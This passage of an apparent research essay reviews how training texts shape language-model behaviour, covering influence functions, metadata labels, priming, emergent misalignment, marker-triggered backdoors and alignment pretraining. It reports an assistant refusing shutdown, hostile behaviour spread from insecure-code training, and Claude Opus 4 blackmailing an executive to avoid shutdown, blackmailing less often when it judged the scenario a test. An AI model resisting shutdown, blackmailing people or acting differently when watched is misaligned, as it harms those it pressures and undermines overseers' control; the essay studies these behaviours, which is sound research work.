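| The whole corpus | At least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or 10,000 passages that shared words with the question | Rare texts with a large influence |
| The model that gave the answer | Smaller base models | Effects of further training and of size |

They checked the approximation of *H* on the smallest model, and it did about as well as a much slower standard method. But they compared both methods with a theoretical quantity that describes small changes around the trained model, not with the result of retraining the model without a particular text. Earlier studies had found that influence functions often predict that result poorly.

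Ruis, Mozes and colleagues came closer to testing this for language models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They removed the examples scored as most influential from a model's fine-tuning data and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. This suggests that the scores partly reflect causal influence, at least for the highest-scoring examples. It does not show that the scores are equally accurate for the base model's much larger training corpus.

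### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues report that the influential texts changed with the size of the model. In the smallest model, these texts often had only a few words in common with the question or the answer, while in the largest they tended to share a theme with them.

| Prompt | An influential text for the model with 810 million parameters | An influential text for the model with 52 billion parameters |
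|---|---|---|
| A word problem about selling clips to friends | A legal text about the clips on an elevator | A passage that calculates how many friends four girls have on average |
| A request for a plan to make many paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An essay on machines that might conceal their abilities to preserve themselves |
| A proposal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on misinformation that contains "a race to the bottom" | A text on designing an AI's goals so that it does less damage |
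| A request to name Canada's prime minister incorrectly | A post about the band Nickelback | A satire on Brexit set in Scottish villages |

Some of these examples come from a little further down the rankings, so the table makes the contrast look somewhat neater than it is. The models also differed less on simple facts. For a prompt about how economists measure inflation, the influential texts for both the smallest and the largest model named the Consumer Price Index.

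The pattern fits Liu and Chu's finding that small models respond more to words and large ones more to topic and style. It suggests that the word-association view describes small models fairly well, while larger models rely more on the features that make a text a satire or a warning. But a single large model can depend on both word associations and broader themes. When Grosse and colleagues looked only at the lower or upper layers of the largest model, the top texts again shared words with the question. Texts with a common theme appeared mostly when they looked at the middle layers.

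Word order also mattered. In an experiment with an invented country, a text that mentioned the first president's office before his name, as the prompt did, had much more influence than one that put the name first. This agrees with the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one order fail to recall it in the other. A relevant text can therefore receive a low influence score merely because of its word order.

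### The model that did not want to be shut down

One of the questions came from a conversation with an early research assistant from Anthropic. The user said that the experiment was over and asked the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning" and wanted to continue.

For the model with 810 million parameters, the influential texts included an article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing" without a majority, and a passage about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. These texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had nothing to do with its subject.

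For the model with 52 billion parameters, most of the influential texts were science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being, often one that wants to survive. In the most influential passage, a spaceship's computer called Hal says it is sorry that the crew can't stay. The second is about a man in a desert who is close to dying of thirst and faces a snake. It contains no AI, but it shares the answer's theme of wanting to stay alive.

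Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the answer. They searched only part of the corpus, so they could have missed some, but their method does detect obvious copying. When they tested it on six famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the texts ranked most influential always contained the quotation. The influence was also spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. In the largest model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and adding another copy of a text with a score of 0.1 would make the whole answer only about 10% more probable.

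The model therefore probably did not reproduce its refusal from a memorized passage. Grosse and colleagues found no influential texts about complex planning, so they think the model imitated how such characters behave. They consider the lack of planning texts weak evidence, because an ability to plan might come from many texts that each contribute very little.

Influence scores show which texts made the refusal more probable, but not why the assistant refused instead of agreeing. The same science fiction might also have made a reluctant "yes" more probable. To explain the choice, researchers would have to calculate each text's influence on the *difference* between the log-probabilities of the two answers. They would also have to include the assistant's further training, which Grosse and colleagues left out.

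### Facts, calculations and translations

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to find out whether models retrieve answers or work them out. They gave 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they scored 5 million training documents. The mathematical questions asked for simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of an equation.

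| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Two questions | None |
| Slope questions (of 20) with a general method in the top 100 documents | 16 | 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find answers to individual steps in the sample, but these were further down the rankings and the models did not seem to rely on them. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. We would expect this if the models looked up facts but learned a general method for slopes.

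Ruis and colleagues also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation. They mostly found no such correlation for these, so similar wording can't explain the whole pattern, though some of it did seem to come from the format of the solutions. The main weakness is the size of the sample, because the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for such basic calculations.

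Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, avoided sampling by counting phrases in an entire corpus. They took a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer, and estimated how strongly the corpus connects them:

p(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in the same document) / count(question phrase).

Wang and colleagues then checked whether answer phrases with a higher value also received a higher probability from the Pythia models, which were trained on this corpus. A strong rank correlation means that a model's answers follow the frequencies in its training text. They call this *distributional memorization*. It was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a test of general knowledge that includes some reasoning, and insignificant for translation. It increased with model size only for trivia. The corpus contained no long passages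 from the tests, so the models had not simply memorized the questions with their answers.

A gradient-based estimate of influence ranked the three tasks in the same order. But Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of this correlation, so they treat a weak correlation as generalization even if the model learned from differently worded texts that their counts missed. A strong correlation is ambiguous too, because a model might learn a frequent fact from many texts without storing any one of them.

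Together, the two studies suggest that the stored-text view works better for recalling facts than for calculating or translating. Ending the juice story is more like answering a slope question than recalling a fact, because the model could have learned from many texts how stories about careless people and strange drinks usually end.

### When only the framing changes

To find out how framing works, researchers would have to compare the training texts that influence a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in framing. None of the three studies of influence does this, although Grosse and colleagues used two sets of prompts that come fairly close.

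One set of prompts is about the prime minister of Canada. The answer to the plain prompt, "The Prime Minister of Canada is", is "Justin Trudeau". In the other prompt, a user claims to have a rare condition that makes true statements look false, and explicitly asks for a wrong answer. The assistant names Justin Bieber and credits him with replacing hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". For the largest model, the 50 training texts that most influenced this answer included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. Plain facts usually depend on texts that state them, so the texts behind "Justin Trudeau" were probably quite different. But since the second user asked for false information and the two answers differ, it would not be surprising if the influential texts differed even if framing had no effect of its own.

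For the other set, Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown question and its answer into Korean and Turkish. They then measured how much the ten English texts with the most influence on the English version influenced the translations. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. A larger model therefore continues to rely on some of the same texts when almost every token of the prompt changes. That is evidence against the view that only the words matter, but the translations kept the scene the same. To explain the juice story, we would need the opposite test, which changes the scene and keeps most of the words. Grosse and colleagues also did not report which Korean or Turkish texts might have replaced the English ones.

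A direct test is possible with OLMo 2 32B, since its corpus is public and Ruis and colleagues have already calculated influence for a slightly larger model. Researchers could use the base version and several dozen pairs of ominous and neutral stories, like those proposed for the juice test. Both stories in a pair would be about the same harmless drink, and both would have the same two possible endings, one in which the drinker dies and one in which the drinker is fine. The quantity to explain would be the effect of the framing on the odds of a death:

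*f* = log[p(death | ominous) / p(fine | ominous)] − log[p(death | neutral) / p(fine | neutral)].

The formula for influence is linear in *f*, so researchers could calculate a text's influence on each of the four log-probabilities and add and subtract the results. A high score would mean that the text made the model more sensitive to the framing. If a text made death more probable by the same amount in both stories, those effects would cancel out.

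A random sample of 5 million 512-token passages covers about 0.06% of OLMo's corpus, so it has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including any particular story. Searching the whole corpus for similar wording would help, but Grosse and colleagues point out that this can bias a comparison. If each prompt has its own search results, the influential texts may differ only because the searches returned different texts. Researchers should therefore combine the results for both prompts, add a random sample, and score every text for both prompts.

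They would also need pairs in which the wording changes but the framing does not, because any change to a prompt will alter the scores a little. Only a clearly larger change in the ominous and neutral pairs would be evidence of an effect of framing. Readers who do not know the scores could then classify the top texts. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Texts with the most influence on the effect of the framing |
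|---|---|
| Word associations | Texts of any kind that contain words from the ominous details near words about death |
| Kind of text | Cautionary tales and similar stories, including ones with few words in common with the prompt |
| Stored text | One or a few stories with a very similar plot or ending, which account for most of the influence |

Even a well-designed test could miss the effect, because the calculations by Grosse and Ruis leave out the attention layers. Niu and colleagues found that certain attention heads make a model repeat words from its prompt. If framing works mainly through attention, the endings might change while the influential texts stay nearly the same. A clear change in which texts are influential would therefore be more informative than no change, and researchers could confirm it by training a model without those texts.

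## What happens when the training texts are changed

Influence scores only estimate how a model would respond if its training texts had been different. Researchers can test more directly whether framing selects among things a model has learned from different texts by changing the texts and training a model on them. If framing works this way, changing one group of texts should alter the response to prompts that suggest that group, even if the prompts stay the same. These experiments take a lot of computing, so most use small models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that each training run for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

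### Web addresses as labels

The simplest change is to tell the model where each text comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out of the last 10% so that the model would also work with ordinary prompts. The loss covered only the documents, so the model learned what kind of text follows an address but not how to predict the address itself.

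Gao and colleagues then put addresses in front of test questions. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on four multiple-choice tests, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Address before the question | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org (a message board known for offensive posts) | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
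| www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The model scored higher on all four tests when the question followed the trivia site's address than when it followed the message board's. With about 1,000 questions per test, a gap of one or two points could be chance, but the 7.3-point gap on the common sense test is probably real. The question and the possible answers were the same each time, so this comparison isolates the effect of framing better than most.

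Gao and colleagues also tried invented web addresses, one for each of ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, along with solved examples. The average score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while that of an ordinary model rose from 55.7 to 55.8. A model can't have stored pages from a site that doesn't exist, so a real gain would have to come from generalization, presumably from words like "fact" and "quiz". The ordinary model was given the same words and hardly improved, which would count against a simple association with those words. But half a point is small enough to be chance, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

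Gao and colleagues also tried replacing every address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The model's average score without a label was again 56.7, so the general benefit of the labels came from showing the model which documents belong together, not from what the addresses mean. When they kept the addresses until the end of training, the average without an address fell to 50.3, well below the ordinary model, apparently because the model trained this way had come to depend on being told the source.

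### When labels make inference worse

A model that is always given a label gets less training in inferring the kind of text from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half of the training texts had the label, and the other half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string without a label and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

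| Choices revealed by the label in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. With longer prompts, they did about as well as the model without labels, and sometimes better. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar from the models' activations. For the two models with the most detailed labels, the classifiers did no better than chance after five tokens, but most of the gap disappeared with longer prompts.

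So the models failed to complete the string in the same conditions where they failed to identify the grammar. This is good evidence that identifying the kind of text helps a model continue it, at least in an artificial language. It also suggests that models learn to identify the kind of text because their training requires it. The average loss without labels was nearly the same for all four models, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have missed the difference.

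Results on ordinary text also depend on the length of the prompt. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Training with full URLs raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five solved examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it included none. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

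Labels for quality, topic and format did not speed up training in this study. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that other labels can help too if they are detailed enough. A model trained with such labels performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 100 billion.

A label can still affect the output even if it does nothing for training. When Fan and colleagues put a suitable topic and format in front of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.0%. They also amplified the effect of labels by calculating each token's score as

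*u*(no label) + γ × [*u*(label) − *u*(no label)].

The bracketed term is the label's effect on that token's score. With γ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary score with the label, and a larger γ exaggerates the label's effect. For example, if a label raises a token's score from 1.0 to 1.6, γ = 1.5 gives 1.9. The same subtraction could measure how the ominous details in the juice story affect the score of each possible next word.

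Labels are now used in training large models as well as in small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of training texts. Researchers who study framing in newer models may therefore need to know whether the developers used such labels.

### The same question in two countries

A question such as "When does the school year start?" has different answers in the United States and Australia. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, collected 1,700 such ambiguous questions, each with the right answers for two countries. They trained pairs of models on the same 42 billion tokens of news. One model in each pair was trained with the address, country and continent of every article, and the other with only the article. They then tested both models on each question twice, once with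 each country's label. The researchers counted the answer as switching if a model's scores favored the labeled country's answer both times.

| Size of the model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both the prompts and the training data form minimal pairs. The labels in the training data helped, but they explain only a small part of the switching. In the larger model, they led to about 47 more switches in 1,700 pairs, while tripling the number of parameters led to about 260 more in models trained without labels. Evidently, an ordinary model can learn from the articles alone which facts go with which country. Even so, the better of the two large models failed to switch in three quarters of the cases. Each condition had only one training run, so the differences between the columns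 may partly reflect chance in training.

Mukherjee and colleagues also left out all the articles from one continent at a time. The models then predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels. A label can help a model use what it has learned about a place, but it can't make up for articles missing from its training data. We should expect this if framing selects among learned content. The result is compatible with both retrieval and generalization, because a model may have learned when the Australian school year starts from one article or from a thousand.

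### Labels for good and bad text

Labels can also record what people think of a text. In an early experiment of this kind, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how offensive each sentence in a corpus was. They put one special token before acceptable sentences and another before offensive ones, then trained a 124-million-parameter model on the labeled text. To get inoffensive text from the model, they started its output with the token for acceptable sentences.

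The average score for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with labels, about 13 times lower. The labeled model had learned from the same offensive sentences, but a single token at the start of its output made it much less likely to write anything similar. The real difference is probably a little smaller, because the same classifier assigned the labels and graded the output. A model could get a low score by learning to write offensive text that the classifier misses.

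A token in the prompt is still only one clue among many. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with the same sum over kinds of text that Xie and colleagues used. An ordinary model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit has to infer the source from the prompt, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to shift it towards Reddit. A model that receives the source separately and relies on it doesn't have to infer it.

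Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model on this principle. It receives 844 types of label through a separate part of the network that the text can't alter. The labels describe features of the next passage, identified from another model's activations. The researchers also joined pieces of different documents in the training texts, so the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to use the labels. They report that the model followed its labels even when user prompts were designed to push it the other way, and that the same prompts defeated the usual methods of steering comparable models.

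This fits the view that ordinary models infer the kind of text from the prompt, but it is not a clean test because the new model differs from ordinary ones in both its architecture and its training texts. A model that had learned to ignore earlier text for any reason would also be harder to influence through a prompt. In a smaller comparison, Castillo and colleagues used models with the same number of parameters (400 million) and the same training method, and the separate labels again gave better control.

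### One new text

Labels change how a model learns from an entire corpus. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the effect of adding a single text. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the study's 1,320 short texts, which range from plain facts to nonsense and each contain one of 12 keywords for a color, place, job or food. One claims that hurricanes are popular gathering places and that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion.

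The researchers inserted one text at a time into the further training of an existing model. At each of 20 to 40 consecutive steps, it replaced one of the eight examples in the batch. They then tested the model on other prompts with the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". After learning the hurricane text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. They measured the effect as

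priming score = average of p(keyword | test prompt) after training / p(keyword | test prompt) before training,

where the average runs over the test prompts. A score of 100 means that the keyword became 100 times as probable on average. This may still be rare in practice, for example if the probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001.

Sun and colleagues could predict the score from the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training on that text. The keyword tended to spread to other prompts when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with little priming above that level. The pattern appeared in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). It also held among texts with the same keyword. Those texts share their test prompts, so the starting probability in the formula is the same for all of them and can't explain the pattern.

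To test whether surprise causes the spread, the researchers rewrote 48 texts with particularly strong effects so that they led up to the keyword in smaller steps, which made it less surprising. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. The rewriting also changed other things, but simpler rewrites reduced priming less.

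The pattern was already visible after a model had been trained on a text just three times, 20 steps apart. However, each batch contained only eight examples, so the new text had far more weight than a web page normally has among the trillions of tokens in a large corpus.

Sun and colleagues call the effect priming, but it can last longer than the effects of prompts described so far. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its influence ends when it is removed from the input. Training on the hurricane text changes the weights, and the model may then mention vermilion to a user whose prompt has nothing to do with hurricanes or joy. When the researchers put the same texts into the prompt instead, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. This fits the copying that Niu and colleagues found, which makes earlier words more likely whether or not they are surprising.

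The vermilion answer is a poor generalization from a single known source, the new text. It does not repeat a passage, since the new text does not mention polluted water. A search of the corpus for the answer's wording would have missed this source.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the changes that training would have made to PaLM 2's parameters. The model still learned the new text almost as well, but the priming score fell by a median of 96%. This shows that a model can memorize a text without applying its keyword to other subjects, though the researchers can't explain why the method works.

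The result also shows a limit to how well framing selects from what a model has learned. The word "vermilion" was already in the model's vocabulary, but training on a strange text about hurricanes made the model more likely to use it, even in answers to plain questions. Keywords spread much less to prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries, so the topic had some influence on what the model used, and more than the strangeness of the source did.

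### Narrow training that spreads or stays tied to a cue

As with vermilion, the effects of training on insecure code can spread beyond the training texts, and they can involve much more than a single word. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Nothing in these examples mentioned hostility towards people. The trained model nevertheless gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

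The trained model gave more such answers when the researchers asked it to reply in a template that looked like code. They also trained a version on examples where insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a particular marker. This version seemed normal unless a question contained the marker. Both results suggest that a model can tie a general change in behavior to cues that happened to be present in training, so a test with ordinary prompts could miss the change entirely.

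The reason for the behavior also matters. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behavior. Tice and colleagues list it among the best available defenses against such spreading. This is a rare case where changing only the framing of the training examples changes what a model learns from them.

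In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In other contexts, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which identifies him by itself. The model took on the character of Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

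These results are hard to explain as retrieval of the new texts, because a list of bird names contains no information about the telegraph. The model must have connected the names with what it had already learned about the period when people used them. It is simpler to suppose that the model had inferred when its author was writing, although word associations alone could perhaps explain a single answer about the telegraph.

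In the experiment most relevant to framing, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second Terminator film. When they told it that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The training examples had taught it the opposite, so the date triggered behavior that the model could only have learned in its earlier training, presumably from texts about the films. This is close to what people mean when they say that a prompt makes a model draw on a different part of its corpus. But the researchers had first trained the model to play a Terminator, and the experiment does not show whether it used a few plot summaries or a general idea of the films.

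### Texts about AI

Grosse and colleagues found that science fiction about AI had influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. Tice and colleagues tested more directly whether such texts affect behavior. They trained four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first corpus was ordinary web text. They removed most texts about AI from the second, along with texts that portray intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer Hal, negatively. They made the other two by adding artificial documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. These documents describe AI systems that choose either the harmful or the responsible action in difficult situations, and include news articles, research papers and science fiction.

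The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The prompts cast the model as an AI assistant. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and the added documents cover situations like those in these questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and produced no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

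| Training texts | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

The prompts were the same for all four models, so the differences must come from training. The effect of the responsible examples was very large, and it also appeared for the textbook questions. There were no documents about the situations in those questions for the model to recall, so it must have generalized. It may not have generalized very far, though, since both sets of questions deal with themes such as deception and the pursuit of power.

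The evidence that texts about harmful AI make a model worse is weaker. Random guessing would produce the harmful action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's rate of 45% may reflect uncertainty more than a harmful tendency. The added texts raised that rate by only 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The model trained without texts about AI did choose the harmful action less often, but the filter flagged more than 9% of the documents in the main corpus, and removing that much text could have had other effects. The filter also removed fiction and nonfiction together, so the experiment does not show that science fiction was the cause.

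Further training as an assistant reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen responsible examples chose the harmful action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model that had seen harmful examples chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may make it easier to train away. If so, more training texts about dangerous AI would not necessarily make an assistant more dangerous.

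The timing of the responsible examples made only a small difference. Models that saw them throughout training chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time after assistant training. Models that saw about a tenth as many, in an extra stage at the end of base training, did so 15.2% of the time. All the models trained on responsible examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in general tests of ability. Training on these examples also failed to stop bad behavior learned in narrow training from spreading.

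To test the effect of framing, the main comparison also needs a prompt that describes a human manager in the same situation. If the words "You are an AI assistant" make the model draw on what it learned about AI, the added documents should matter much less with the human manager prompt. If they mattered just as much, the model would have learned something about good behavior in general, and the role in the prompt would have little effect. The models are public, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

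### The blackmail scenarios

A dispute about Anthropic's safety tests raises the same question for much more capable models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test, and models from several other companies did so at similar rates.

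Critics, among them the blogger nostalgebraist, objected that the scenario reads like fiction. The inbox contained a threat, a secret, a deadline and little unrelated to the plot, whereas a real inbox contains hundreds of dull messages. On this view, a model that has learned how such stories continue would predict blackmail. The test would then resemble the juice story, in which every detail also points to a bad ending.

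The researchers had considered whether the models recognized the test, and in a further experiment they asked Claude Opus 4 to think about whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This seems to count against the critics, because a model that was just playing along with a story should have no reason to stop when it noticed nothing was at stake.

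But the critics can reasonably answer that a character in a thriller also believes the events are real, so the statement could be part of the story. The researchers did not randomly assign the statements to runs, and a run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to contain the claim that the scenario was real. A model that mentions a test may also behave well because a test calls for good behavior. The two percentages show that the model's account of its situation is correlated with its actions, but not which causes the other.

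Even if the critics are right, the behavior could still be dangerous. The juice story could only produce a strange paragraph, but a model with an email account can send the threat, which would matter to the executive who receives it regardless of the genre it came from. The critics' argument does suggest that blackmail should be less common in ordinary use, where few situations look so much like a plot.

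To test the argument, researchers could keep the affair and the shutdown but place them among hundreds of routine emails. If blackmail then became rare even in runs where the model had clearly noticed both facts, the fictional framing would be the likely reason for the original blackmail. They could also give the original scenario to models trained with and without stories about AI systems that fight for survival. Tice and colleagues' models are too small to act as email agents, so this experiment would require training a much larger model at least twice.
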